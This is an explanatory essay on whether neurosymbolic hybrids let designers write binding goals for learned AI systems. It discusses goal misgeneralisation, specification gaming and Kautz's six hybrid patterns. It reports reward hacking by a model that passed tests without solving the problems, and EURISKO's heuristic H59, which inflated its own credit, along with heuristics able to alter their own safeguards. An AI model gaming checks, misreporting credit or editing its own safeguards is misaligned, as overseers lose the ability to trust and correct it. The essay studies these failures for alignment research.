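# Neurosymbolic hybrids as a way to give learned AI systems goals that designers can specify

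## Written goals, learned goals and the idea of combining them

Neurosymbolic AI joins neural networks, which learn from data, to symbolic components, which apply stated rules to explicit symbols. A symbolic component might be a planner, a logic checker, a store of facts or an ordinary computer program. Researchers build these hybrids hoping to improve accuracy, reduce the need for data and produce answers that people can trace. Some also hope to regain a kind of control that AI designers used to have. The designer of a knowledge-based program typed in its goal, and could read it, show it to a colleague and change it. With a neural network, the designer chooses a training procedure and then runs tests to find out what the network does.

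### A goal that the designer can read

STRIPS, a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, is a good place to see a written goal at work. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, traced it through a problem with a robot and two objects, B and C. The program keeps a world model, a list of logical statements that it treats as true. At the start the list is ATR(a), AT(B,b), AT(C,c): the robot is at place a, object B is at b and object C is at c. The designer's goal is a formula in the same notation:

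AT(B,k) ∧ ¬AT(C,c)

In words, B is at place k and C is not at place c. The robot has two actions.

| Action | What must hold first | What stops being true | What becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| goto(x,y): go from x to y | robot at x | robot at x | robot at y |
| push(u,x,y): push object u from x to y | u at x, robot at x | u at x, robot at x | u at y, robot at y |

By convention, anything an action's entry doesn't mention stays the same, so the designer doesn't have to list everything each action leaves unchanged.

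A theorem prover tests whether the goal formula follows from the world model. At the start it does not, so the program looks for an action that would supply what is missing and makes that action's precondition a subgoal. Moving C away from c requires push(C,c,y), with the destination y not yet chosen. The robot must be at c for that push, so goto(a,c) has to come first. Moving B to k requires push(B,b,k), and the robot must be at b to do it. Since a push leaves the robot beside the object it pushed, the program can get the robot to b by setting y to b. The finished plan is goto(a,c), push(C,c,b), push(B,b,k).

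C ends up at b only because the robot had to go there anyway. The goal formula doesn't specify where C should end up, except that it can't be c. A designer who cares where C goes can see the omission and fix it by replacing ¬AT(C,c) with AT(C,a). The same two actions then give a different plan: goto(a,c), push(C,c,a), goto(a,b), push(B,b,k). The line of logic holds the system's goal content, meaning whatever in a system determines which outcomes it works towards, and the search determines only what that line leaves open.

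The example assumes that the symbols match the room. Nilsson and Fikes separate an operator, which edits statements in the model, from the routine that moves the robot. If a box slips during the push, the model will still contain AT(B,k) even though the box is somewhere else. The link between a symbol and the thing it stands for is usually called grounding, and nothing in the planner itself guarantees it.

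### What training leaves undecided

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to improve the network's outputs according to a score the designer has written, either a loss, which measures errors, or a reward, which measures success. In reinforcement learning, the network chooses actions in an environment, and training makes the choices that led to reward more likely. The designer writes the reward, but it is used only to adjust the weights during training, and any goal the finished network has is somewhere in those weights.

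Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations that an agent can learn a goal that differs from its written reward. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, giving it a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past enemies and obstacles competently, but it ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. This behaviour fitted both "move right" and "move to the wall at the end" as the learned goal, and further experiments favoured "move right".

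*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that there was nothing wrong with the reward in the coin game. A designer who rewards the wrong thing has misspecified the goal. Goal misgeneralisation is a separate failure that can happen even when the designer has specified the goal perfectly, because some other goal fits the training experience just as well.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in just 2% of levels made a large difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins wherever they were. The amount of variety needed depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rewarded a simulated mouse for finding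 cheese in mazes where the cheese was nearly always in the top left corner. Under standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least roughly 10% of the training mazes. In a related task, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, it was enough to separate the two in 1% of the mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem explains the threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a share α of the training levels separates the true goal from the substitute, and training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average score. An agent that pursues the substitute loses nothing on the remaining levels, so it loses at most α overall. If α ≤ ε, that agent counts as fully trained, and the training objective gives no reason to prefer a better one. The researchers also tested a remedy, in which an adversary keeps choosing the levels where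 the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. Every version they tried worked in the corner maze when 1% of the levels separated the two goals. The weaker versions failed when such levels were rarer still, and the method requires a correct reward on exactly those levels, where a designer is most likely to have made a mistake.

Agents can learn stable preferences that nobody wrote, and these can make their behaviour predictable outside training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek objects of a given colour and shape, most of them on two targets in succession. They then watched each agent choose between two objects in a maze, using 276 different pairs of objects and 100 runs with each pair. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90%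 of the pairs held back for checking. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, even for features that the second target lacked.

The same ambiguity also arises outside mazes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent whose training labels are always correct. The agent may learn to predict the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they predict different labels in a case that would fool the engineer.

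All of this comes from toy settings or from definitions, and it shows only that a reward does not necessarily determine a system's goal. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an overview of safety research priorities, states that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, today's frontier systems have. Alignment research therefore focuses mostly on how systems behave.

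### Why learned systems took over anyway

Knowledge-based AI declined despite its readable goals, because engineers also had to write everything else by hand, and that was harder. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s ran on rules that engineers got by interviewing specialists. Some did well, such as MYCIN, which used about 450 rules and diagnosed blood infections as well as some experts. But the interviews were slow, large collections of rules were hard to maintain, and the programs failed on cases slightly outside their subject. Nobody found a workable set of rules for recognising a face or following speech. From about 2012, neural networks trained on large datasets with graphics processors overtook the alternatives in vision, speech recognition and translation. Many researchers see this history as an example of the "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods given more computation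 win in the end. The move to learned systems meant giving up some control, and *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes learning from data alone as offering limited control over what is learned.

### The proposal

The hybrid proposal would keep the learned capability but move the goal, or at least the rules, into a part that people can read. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) describes this as changing alignment from its current reliance on reinforcement learning to explicit symbolic knowledge shared between people and the system. He distinguishes hybrid systems, in which a network and a symbolic component stay distinct and communicate, from integrated ones, in which the logic shapes the network's architecture or loss.

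That separation matters a good deal to a designer who wants control. A rule that enters only through the loss is just one of the influences on the weights. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it. A penalty allows compliance to be traded against other objectives and guarantees nothing about future inputs, whereas an explicit layer can check, restrict, repair or reject each output as the system runs.

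Four kinds of symbolic part recur in these designs, and the goal sits in a different place with each.

A planner takes a goal formula and a list of actions, then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, as STRIPS did. In a hybrid, a neural network might turn a request in English into the formula, or suggest which branches of the search to try.

A rule checker tests output that something else has produced. Proof assistants are rule checkers, and so are shields, which block or replace actions that could break a formal safety rule.

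Knowledge graphs store facts as entities and the relations between them, with an ontology that limits which entities may be connected. In a medical example from Chiatti and colleagues, a program learned a rule from a graph of drugs, genes and symptoms: a drug is likely to treat a symptom if it targets a gene associated with that symptom. Such a graph can influence a system's conclusions, but it contains only facts, so another part of the system has to hold the goal.

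A synthesised program is code that a program-writing system produces and an ordinary computer runs. People can read the code and sometimes prove things about it before it runs. Singapore AISI lists verifiable program synthesis among the ways to build a system guaranteed to meet its specification.

A specification here is a formal statement of what a system should achieve or must not do. In many hybrids, a neural component generates candidate plans, proofs, programs or actions, and a symbolic checker accepts or rejects each one against the specification. This works only as well as the specification captures what the designer wants. The STRIPS robot, for example, would have satisfied ¬AT(C,c) if it had shoved C into a doorway. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets the stated requirement without doing what the designer wanted. Trained systems do this too. Singapore AISI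 cites a model that wrote "let's hack" while working on programming tasks and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems.

Researchers disagree about how far the proposal has got. d'Avila Garcez admits that the leading AI companies have not adopted neurosymbolic AI as a mainstream approach. Marra and colleagues, writing in 2026, say symbolic methods are already central to the development of frontier models, which use solvers and proof checkers as tools and as sources of training signal. Both can be right. A solver that a language model calls and a proof checker that checks its work during training both add capability, but neither has to contain the goal of the system as a whole.

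### Whole goals and constraints

Much of what is called control in this field concerns constraints, which forbid some outputs or actions but don't specify what to aim for. Chiatti and colleagues list both safety requirements, which say that the system must never enter a state deemed unsafe, and performance requirements, which say that it must reach a desired state within a given time. Only the performance requirement is a goal, since a robot could satisfy many safety requirements by never moving.

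The coin game shows why the difference matters. If a designer had given the agent a perfect shield that blocked every fatal move, the agent would still have run past the coin to the end of the level, only more safely, because constraints alone leave the agent's goal in its learned weights.

The STRIPS goal formula describes only the final state, so a plan can do damage along the way and still satisfy it. A designer who cares about the route has to add a constraint on every intermediate state, for instance that C must never be at b. That constraint would have ruled out the three-step plan and forced a longer one.

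### Four questions to ask of any hybrid

How much control a hybrid returns to its designer depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Can the designer write the goal down? For boxes in a room this is trivial. For a system that is supposed to serve people it may not be possible even in principle, since, as Singapore AISI notes, nobody has settled how to define a user's true goals when preferences are malleable or incomplete. Engineers call the check on this step validation: does the specification, as written, meet the need?

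2. Do the symbols mean what the designer means? When a network supplies the symbols, the rules may fail to pin them down. Marra and colleagues imagine a network that must read three handwritten digits, with a single rule as its only guidance: the first two must add up to the third. Reading every image as 0 satisfies the rule perfectly.

3. Does the written goal decide what the system does? In STRIPS it does, because the search succeeds only when the goal formula follows from the world model. In CoinRun the reward was written down correctly and did not decide the agent's behaviour in new levels. Hybrids fall anywhere between these, and the most direct test is to change the written goal, leave the rest alone, and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

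4. What does the explicit part cost in capability? Rules that are wrong or too strict can make a system worse at its job, and exact reasoning can be expensive. Some hybrids must add up the probabilities of all the ways a formula can come true, a task that is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. The cost can also be negative: Marra and colleagues point out that modern solvers handle problems with millions of variables, far beyond what any person could reason through.

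## The arguments for and against recovering control through explicit parts

The argument for using hybrids to regain control has four premises. Three are that the answers to the first three questions above are yes, and the fourth is about training. Advocates rarely state all four together.

1. The designer can write the goal down, or at least the parts that matter most.
2. Its symbols mean what the designer means.
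3. The written goal decides what the system does.
4. Training without a written goal gives designers less control.

If all four premises hold, explicit parts restore some of the control that designers lost when learned systems became dominant. Different advocates rely on different premises, so an objection to one version of the argument may not affect another.

### Marcus on the missing place for a check

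Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, relies mostly on premise 4. In Carnegie Council's podcast interview *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he argued that a system which learns everything from raw data has no values built in. He gave the example of an attempt to use OpenAI's GPT-3 for suicide prevention, in which a user asked whether to kill themselves and the model replied that it thought they should. Marcus said a developer of ordinary software would add a validity check to rule out such answers, much as a database query returns only the records with a given ZIP code, but he saw nothing inside GPT-3 that such a check could work on.

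A developer can, however, put the check outside the model and hold back each answer until it passes. The check has to recognise encouragement of suicide in any wording, and rules written by hand do that badly, so the developer would probably train a second network to do it. The rule would then be explicit, but its most important term would be learned, which means Marcus's remedy also needs premise 2.

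Marcus's complaint has also shifted. In 2021 he said that nobody could give GPT-3 an instruction. By December 2025, in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he complained that people tell language models not to hallucinate and "they hallucinate anyway". The later complaint is about how often instructions fail, which researchers can measure.

Marcus wants neural networks to recognise patterns and classical techniques to help with planning and reasoning. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), he calls this a starting point and "not a panacea". The experiment he cites there compares success rates and energy use on a puzzle, so it is evidence about capability. His favourite commercial example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is also evidence about capability. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), he counts it as neurosymbolic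 because a large part of its control program is a nested IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points. Engineers can read those branches, but the user's request still reaches a language model in English, and the model works out what would fulfil it.

### d'Avila Garcez on reading rules out of the network

Artur d'Avila Garcez's proposal depends on premise 3, and in particular on keeping a network and a set of readable rules consistent with each other. The proposal is a repeating cycle: train a network for a while, extract rules that describe it, reason about those rules, then put the corrected knowledge back into the network and train again. Suppose the extraction yields A → B, where A and B each stand for the activation of some set of neurons. A specialist can ask what minimal change to A would lower the probability of B below 0.5, or whether B ever occurs without A, and can intervene before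 the next round.

D'Avila Garcez also expects this to improve reliability. A language model feeds each word it produces back in as input, so small errors can compound. Deduction through a chain such as A → B, B → C, C → D works the same way however long the chain is, and he concludes that an approximate symbolic description eliminates the accumulation of errors.

That conclusion is too strong, because deduction passes on errors in the rules, even though it adds none of its own. Suppose each of the three rules fails on 5% of inputs, meaning that its left side is true of the network and its right side is false. Any input where A is true and D is false must break at least one of the rules, so the derived rule A → D can fail on as many as 15% of inputs.

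The argument therefore depends on fidelity, the measured agreement between the extracted rules and the network. d'Avila Garcez calls extraction the main bottleneck and says that for large language models it is a daunting task, "if not impossible". He proposes instead extracting knowledge from small parts of a network while it trains. He also accepts that repeating the cycle does not guarantee a better approximation to the real world.

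Another problem for control is that his scheme lets learning revise a rule that the data contradict. This is sensible for a factual rule, such as one linking a symptom to a disease, but not for a requirement. A bank's past lending may contradict a rule against discrimination thousands of times, and the designer still wants the system to follow the rule. A hybrid that restores designers' control has to separate the statements that data may overturn from those they may not.

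### Logic as a common language

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024), in *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, emphasize premise 2. They describe formal logic as a lingua franca between people and models, and they reject English because it is informal and ambiguous. Their method uses Logic Tensor Networks, a framework that ties each logical predicate to a network's outputs or internal activity and gives formulas a degree of satisfaction. A user queries a trained network with a formula, sees how far the network satisfies it, and can impose the formula as a constraint in the next round of training. The user repeats this process until they judge that the network's values match the user's.

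Their example concerns fairness. Let x and y be people from a protected and an unprotected group, and let G be the network's decision:

∀x,y: Risk(x) = Risk(y) → (G(x) ↔ G(y))

In words, two people in the same risk category must get the same decision. An article from City St George's, the London university where d'Avila Garcez works, gives an English rule with a similar purpose: a decision must not depend on a person's race or gender.

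The formula is much more exact, but it isn't the same rule. A lender might calculate risk partly from an applicant's postcode, in a city where postcode closely tracks race. Two applicants with identical incomes and repayment records could then fall into different risk categories because of where they live, and the formula would allow the lender to accept one and refuse the other. The refused applicant could fairly complain that race had affected the outcome. Logic does help, since anyone who reads the formula can see the word Risk and ask how the lender calculates it, but the designer still has to decide what fairness requires.

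Wagner and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that such queries are not easy to write. Their method also returns the constraint to the network through training, so designers need to measure the network's compliance after each round.

### What a name contributes

A much older objection to premise 2 comes from Drew McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). The paper mocked several bad habits among AI researchers, including the "wishful mnemonic", in which a programmer labels a piece of code UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then takes the label as evidence of what the code does. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces McDermott's remedy, which is to rename the code "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it implements understanding.

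The STRIPS planner is a fair test case. Replacing AT, B, k and every other name in its goal and action table with arbitrary strings changes only the names in the plan it finds. A stranger reading the code could still work out that the program searches until it can derive one particular formula, and in that sense the label GOAL is justified. But the stranger could not discover that the formula is about boxes in a room, because what connects the names to those things lies outside the planner. McDermott's objection therefore challenges premise 2 but not premise 3.

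One reply is that the pattern of relations among symbols carries much of the meaning even without familiar names. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of the content words in sentences with nonsense strings. Large language models could often still make sense of the sentences, for instance by turning "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair".

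The result also counts against Marcus's 2021 view that models which track relations between words have no real comprehension. It is weaker as a defence of premise 2, because those models had already learned from an enormous amount of ordinary language, whereas a designer's rule base may contain a few dozen formulas. With so little structure, a network may satisfy every rule by assigning meanings the designer never intended, which is known as a reasoning shortcut.

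### Purposes that resist writing down

An objection to Premise 1 is that human purposes are too many and too vague to specify. Even the fairness formula, which covers one value in one kind of decision, needs a contestable definition of risk. A general assistant would have to weigh honesty against kindness, and one user's convenience against a stranger's safety, in situations nobody had listed.

Attempts to write down facts have been discouraging too. In 1978 Patrick Hayes called for an all-out effort to express commonsense knowledge in first-order logic. McDermott (1987) argued against the programme in *A critique of pure reason*, saying that too little of everyday thinking is deduction. Values are probably harder to write down than facts about liquids and falling objects, because people disagree about values and change their minds.

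Defenders can limit their claim to narrow tasks, since a designer does not need a theory of human welfare to specify that a robot arm must stay out of a marked area. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez add that nobody has to get the rules right the first time, because users can query the system and revise them. Both replies are sound, but they support a weaker conclusion. Limiting the claim to narrow tasks leaves out general assistants, and revision fixes only the faults that somebody notices.

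One reply is that training has the same problem in another form. A designer who trains on a written reward still has to write that reward, with the same gaps. Training on human judgements avoids having to write the values down, but the designer then cannot read what the system learned from those judgements. Marra and colleagues point out that such feedback mainly shapes behaviour and does not ensure that a system's internal symbols acquire their intended meanings.

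Even so, the objection means that designers cannot, at least for now, write a complete specification for a general-purpose system, though they may still be able to write partial ones. The value of a partial specification depends on what the system does in cases the specification doesn't cover.

### EURISKO and the text of its rules

A capable optimiser pursues a goal as written, errors included. People often raise this objection against trained networks. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University from 1976, is a good test of whether it also applies to older, hand-built systems, because everything in it was symbolic. The program searched for new concepts and for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide further searching (Lenat, 1983).

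In 1981 Lenat used EURISKO to design a fleet for a tournament of the science-fiction wargame Traveller. Players had a budget of a trillion credits and more than a hundred pages of rules on ships and combat. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand. EURISKO then spent about 1,300 hours of computer time simulating battles, changing its designs and turning the lessons into new heuristics. Most human entrants brought about 20 large ships, close to the design that the game's creators had found optimal with their own mathematical model. EURISKO won with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and carrying many small weapons.

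Lenat writes that the program had found loopholes in the rules but had learned very little about naval warfare. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so a ship still had enough crew after the first such hit. Another loophole let a losing player send out a single tiny ship that enemies could not hit, repair the rest of the fleet behind it, and start the battle again.

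Written rules can be corrected, and the organisers did correct theirs, banning repairs among other changes. But EURISKO found a different set of loopholes and won again in 1982 with a fleet made up mostly of fast, unarmoured ships. Lenat thought any hundred-page model of the real world was bound to be incomplete. One program and two tournaments can't establish how many rounds of correction a rule book needs, but they show that its authors could read every line, analyse it by computer and still miss what a search would find. EURISKO achieved Lenat's goal, which was to win, so the specification that failed was the organisers' attempt to describe plausible combat.

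In another episode, EURISKO acted against Lenat's wishes. Every item in the program had a Worth, a number from 0 to 1,000 meant to reflect how useful it had been, and the program recorded where its ideas came from. H59, one of the first heuristics EURISKO produced, quickly rose to a Worth of 999. Lenat's group couldn't see why. When they monitored it, they found that whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

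Lenat took great care over the meanings of symbols. He distinguished six readings of the statement Size(Ships) = Large, including that every ship is large, that there are many ships and that the data about ships fill a lot of memory, and he had the program store each one differently. But Worth was still a wishful mnemonic. It was a number that certain procedures raised and lowered, which would have been plain if it had been named G0034, and H59 had gotten into one of those procedures.

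Adding more rules did not solve the problem, because EURISKO's heuristics had full access to its code, including any safeguards written there. Lenat's group settled on a small body of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. In another case, EURISKO created a heuristic to delete all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible, and by luck this heuristic was one of the first that the program deleted.

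Defenders of explicit design can fairly object that no person wrote H59. EURISKO was a learning system that generated and selected its own symbolic heuristics, and a fixed planner like STRIPS could not have gone wrong in this way. But current hybrids also generate and select candidates, so the lesson applies to them too. Explicit symbols did help Lenat's group diagnose the problem, because they could identify the rule responsible and say exactly what it did. Lenat also reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time and removed heuristics he judged invalid. He credited the first tournament win about 60% to himself and 40% to the program.

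### Where evidence runs out

Experiments can settle much of this debate. Researchers can measure fidelity, in d'Avila Garcez's sense, by comparing extracted rules with the network's behaviour on new inputs, and test a predicate such as Risk against people's labels. They can test Marcus's claim by giving a model the same instruction with and without an outside check and counting the violations. They can also patch a rule book repeatedly and see whether a strong search finds fewer loopholes after each patch.

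Designers cannot find out by experiment what fairness requires, and some of the remaining disagreement is about the word "goal". H59 carried out one fixed action, without representing credit as an outcome or searching for ways to get it. It therefore had no goal in the STRIPS sense, where a goal is a statement that a search is meant to make true. But credit was its goal if the word means whatever outcome a thing's behaviour reliably brings about.

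An English instruction in a language model's prompt counts as a written goal if the definition requires only that a goal be legible, but not if it requires that the goal be binding. The designer can read and change the instruction, but no stated rule connects it to what the model does.

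## Where the goal sits in each kind of hybrid

Whether a written goal binds a system depends largely on how the system's parts connect. In the best-known classification of those connections, Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, sorted hybrids into six patterns. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, restate his scheme and note that researchers have since proposed several others, none universally accepted. Kautz's scheme is useful here because it shows which part calls which. It doesn't show where the goal is, so it helps to follow one example through all six patterns.

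A warehouse robot has to carry parcel 17 from the loading dock to bay 4. The shortest route crosses a packing zone, and the robot must never enter that zone while a person is in it. A designer could write both requirements in answer set programming (ASP), a logic language in which people state rules and a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy them:

```
:- enter(zone,T), person(zone,T).
:- not delivered(p17).
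```

A line that begins with ":-" rules out any solution in which everything after the sign holds. The first line rejects every plan in which the robot enters the zone at a time T when a person is there. The second rejects every plan that leaves parcel 17 undelivered. ASP also has optimisation statements, so the designer could ask for the fastest delivery as well as rule plans out.

The first line has a gap, since a robot already inside when a person walks in doesn't break it. Suppose the designer also wants the robot to stay out for 30 seconds after the last person leaves. The work that change takes varies greatly from one pattern to another.

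### Six ways to connect a network and a program

In Kautz's simplest pattern, symbols appear only in a network's input and output. Language models such as GPT-3 fit this description, because words are symbols. The robot's prompt would contain the delivery order and the zone rule in English, and the model would answer "forward" or "left". To add the 30-second wait, the designer types another sentence. If the robot then waits only ten seconds, there is no faulty line of code to find, but the designer can reword the sentence or train the model further.

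A symbolic program can instead call a network. Kautz's example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, in which a tree search uses networks that learned to evaluate moves and positions. *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming* (Rader and Russo, 2025) describes a system by Agostinelli and colleagues that is closer to the warehouse example. The designer specifies the set of goal states in ASP, without having to list each one, and a network learns to estimate how far any state is from that set.

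In the warehouse, a search of this kind would accept a route only if the parcel reached bay 4 and no step broke the zone rule. The network would affect which routes the search tried first, so a bad estimate could lead to a slow route, or to no route before time ran out. The designer could add the 30-second wait by editing the rule, but the network's estimates wouldn't reflect the change until someone retrained the network, and until then the search might waste time on routes through a closed zone. The estimates matter much more when a search has to stop before it reaches the goal, as AlphaZero's does.

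In many hybrids, the order is reversed, and a network feeds a symbolic reasoner. A network that processes camera images would output facts such as person(zone,T), and a solver would plan from those facts and the written rules. Rader and Russo cite a system that Barbara and colleagues tried on a real case in building electrical control panels. A network recognises the components in a picture of a panel and reconstructs the panel's scheme, and an ASP program compares that scheme with the original schematic to find mistakes.

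Here the rule is binding text, but the network determines when it applies. If the camera network misses a crouching worker, the solver will send the robot into the zone with a plan that satisfies every rule. Designers can allow for some of these errors. ASP-VQA, a system that answers questions about images, can pass several likely labels for an object to the solver. A cautious warehouse designer could close the zone whenever "person" was among the labels. The 30-second wait again requires an edit to the text. An exemption for staff in reflective vests would take more work, because someone would first have to train the network to recognise the vests.

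Rules can also reach a network as training data. *MAPF-GPT* (Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to move many robots across a grid without collisions. LaCAM, a symbolic planner that sees the whole map, solved about 97% of 3.75 million practice problems. The researchers cut its solutions into a billion pairs, each containing what one robot could observe nearby and the move LaCAM had chosen for it, and trained a network to predict the move. The trained network steers each robot from an 11-by-11 patch of the grid, without LaCAM. On a warehouse map unlike those in its training data, a version with 6 million parameters solved 94.1% of the problems.

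Each robot's destination is part of the network's input, so anyone can change it quickly. Andreychuk and colleagues also trained versions with some inputs missing. Success on the warehouse map fell only slightly, to 92.8%, without the destination's coordinates, but it fell to 11.5% without the "cost-to-go" values, which give the length of the shortest path from each nearby cell to the destination. The network therefore depends mostly on numbers that an ordinary shortest-path calculation produces. The delivery goal is explicit outside the network, but the network moves towards it only because of training.

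The rule against collisions exists only in MAPF-GPT's weights, and so would a zone rule taught in the same way. *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that MAPF-GPT has no central step for resolving collisions, and Andreychuk and colleagues give the lack of theoretical guarantees as its main limitation. The network's vocabulary has 67 symbols for things like coordinates, moves and blocked cells, but none for a person.

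To add the 30-second wait, the designer would have to extend the vocabulary, add the new rule to the planner, generate fresh examples and retrain the network. Generating the original examples took nearly 100 hours on two workstations, and training the largest network took another 243 hours on four high-end processors. The designer could avoid this by marking the zone as blocked cells in the input for as long as the robot must stay out. The rule would then be back in explicit code that prepares the map, but a network trained on fixed walls might perform poorly when a wall appears halfway through a journey.

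Moving the planner's knowledge into weights also reduced performance. In a version of the task where robots receive a new destination each time they arrive, a symbolic planner averaged 2.352 arrivals per time step on the warehouse map, while the network averaged 1.270 after extra training on that planner's solutions. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that does better than MAPF-GPT on the original task by letting neighbouring robots exchange four rounds of messages before each move. Nobody specifies what the messages mean, and training adjusts them only through their effect on the robots' moves, so they are another part of the system that is hard for the designer to interpret.

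Kautz's next pattern builds rules into the network itself. Scaraggi and colleagues distinguish a penalty in the loss from a network structure that mirrors the logic of the rule. Logic Tensor Networks, the framework behind Wagner and d'Avila Garcez's fairness example, use the penalty. Suppose the zone rule is handled this way, going round the zone adds 1 to the part of the loss that measures slow delivery, and the chance that a person is in the zone is 0.1. If the system multiplies degrees of truth to represent "and", driving in leaves the rule 0.9 true, a shortfall of 0.1. With a weight of 5 on the shortfall, the penalty is 0.5, so training favours driving through. Raising the weight to 20 increases the penalty to 2, which is more than the loss from the detour, so training then favours going round.

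The formula is the same in both cases, so a colleague who read only that could not tell which robot the designer had built. The delivery goal is in the rest of the loss, or in a reward, and after training both requirements are in the weights. To add the 30-second wait, the designer edits the formula, retrains the network and tests it.

A rule built into the network's structure can be much firmer. Chiatti and colleagues give the example of networks whose architecture guarantees that they respect a symmetry, such as rotation. The guarantee covers only the rules the designer included, and a new rule may require a new design.

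In the last pattern, a network calls a symbolic reasoner. According to Scaraggi and colleagues, Kautz originally described this as a full integration of the two components that no existing system had achieved. A language model that calls outside tools is a looser version, close to Kautz's current work. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page describes his project as enabling large language models to use formal reasoning tools, and lists his 2025 article "Tools Are All You Need". In ReAct, a well-known example of the looser version, the model reasons in words, calls a tool, reads the result and continues. In the warehouse, the model would read the delivery order in its prompt and call a route planner.

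| How the parts connect | Example | Where the delivery goal is | Where the zone rule is | What the network decides | What a rule change takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols enter and leave a network | GPT-3 | Prompt | Prompt | Every move | A new sentence; if the robot ignores it, nobody can locate the fault |
| A program calls a network | AlphaGo; Agostinelli's planner | Goal formula | Formula | Which routes to try first | An edited line; retraining to restore speed |
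| A network feeds a reasoner | Control-panel checker | Goal formula, if the designer writes one | Formula | Whether a person is in the zone | An edited line; training if the rule needs a new concept |
| Rules become training data | MAPF-GPT | Input, which the network learned to follow | Weights | Every move | New examples and retraining |
| Rules shape the network or its loss | Logic Tensor Networks | Loss or reward, then weights | Formula during training, then weights | Every move | An edited formula and retraining, or a new network design |
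| A network calls a reasoner | ReAct | Prompt, then the request to the tool | Prompt or tool | Which tool to call, and what to ask it | A new sentence, or an edit to the tool |

### Rules in the text, aims elsewhere

Only two of the six patterns, a program that calls a network and a network that feeds a reasoner, let the designer write both the delivery goal and the zone rule in binding form. Even in those patterns, the explicit part often contains no goal. The control-panel checker contains a schematic and a way of comparing drawings, but people decide what to do about the mistakes it finds. Rader and Russo also describe a system for self-driving cars, by Suchan and colleagues, in which ASP turns detected objects into factual conclusions about space, change and safety for another part of the car to act on.

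Reinforcement learning produces a similar division. In work by Leonetti and colleagues, an ASP solver computes plans that limit an agent to reasonable actions, and the agent learns from rewards which of those actions to prefer. The learned estimates of reward therefore decide any trade-off that the plans leave open.

In hybrids built on language models, the goal usually stays in the prompt. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes Chimera, an agent for a simulated online business that combines a language model with symbolic checks and a component that predicts the consequences of actions. Chimera made 130% to 198% more profit than agents with only a language model, while customers' trust in the brand held steady or improved. The paper summarizes its design as "Prompts communicate intent; architectures determine capability." By that account, the symbolic and predictive components made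 the agent more capable, but designers still stated its goal in English.

One likely reason for the pattern is that constraints are easier to write than aims. A constraint can test one action at a time and needs only a few symbols, whereas an aim has to rank everything the system might do. Constraints are also easy to add late. Chiatti and colleagues observe that mature industrial products surround their networks with ordinary code that enforces strict rules, and that engineers developed this design largely without help from academic neurosymbolic research.

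### Newer ways to sort hybrids

Chiatti and colleagues' RAIL framework, from August 2026, replaces fixed types with five-step scales for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. The assurances scale, for example, starts with networks that need outside validation. It then moves through relaxed constraints, a mixture of soft and hard constraints, and checks after training, and ends with systems that meet their requirements by design.

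The scales capture changes that Kautz's patterns miss. A program that predicts new links in a knowledge graph moves up the assurances scale if a final check deletes every prediction that breaks the graph's type rules, even though the network hasn't changed. The interfacing scale also shows an imbalance that matters for control. Chiatti and colleagues find that people can easily put knowledge into systems like AlphaGo and AlphaProof, by supplying new game rules or lemmas, but get little explanation out. AlphaGo, for example, can't show why a move is promising.

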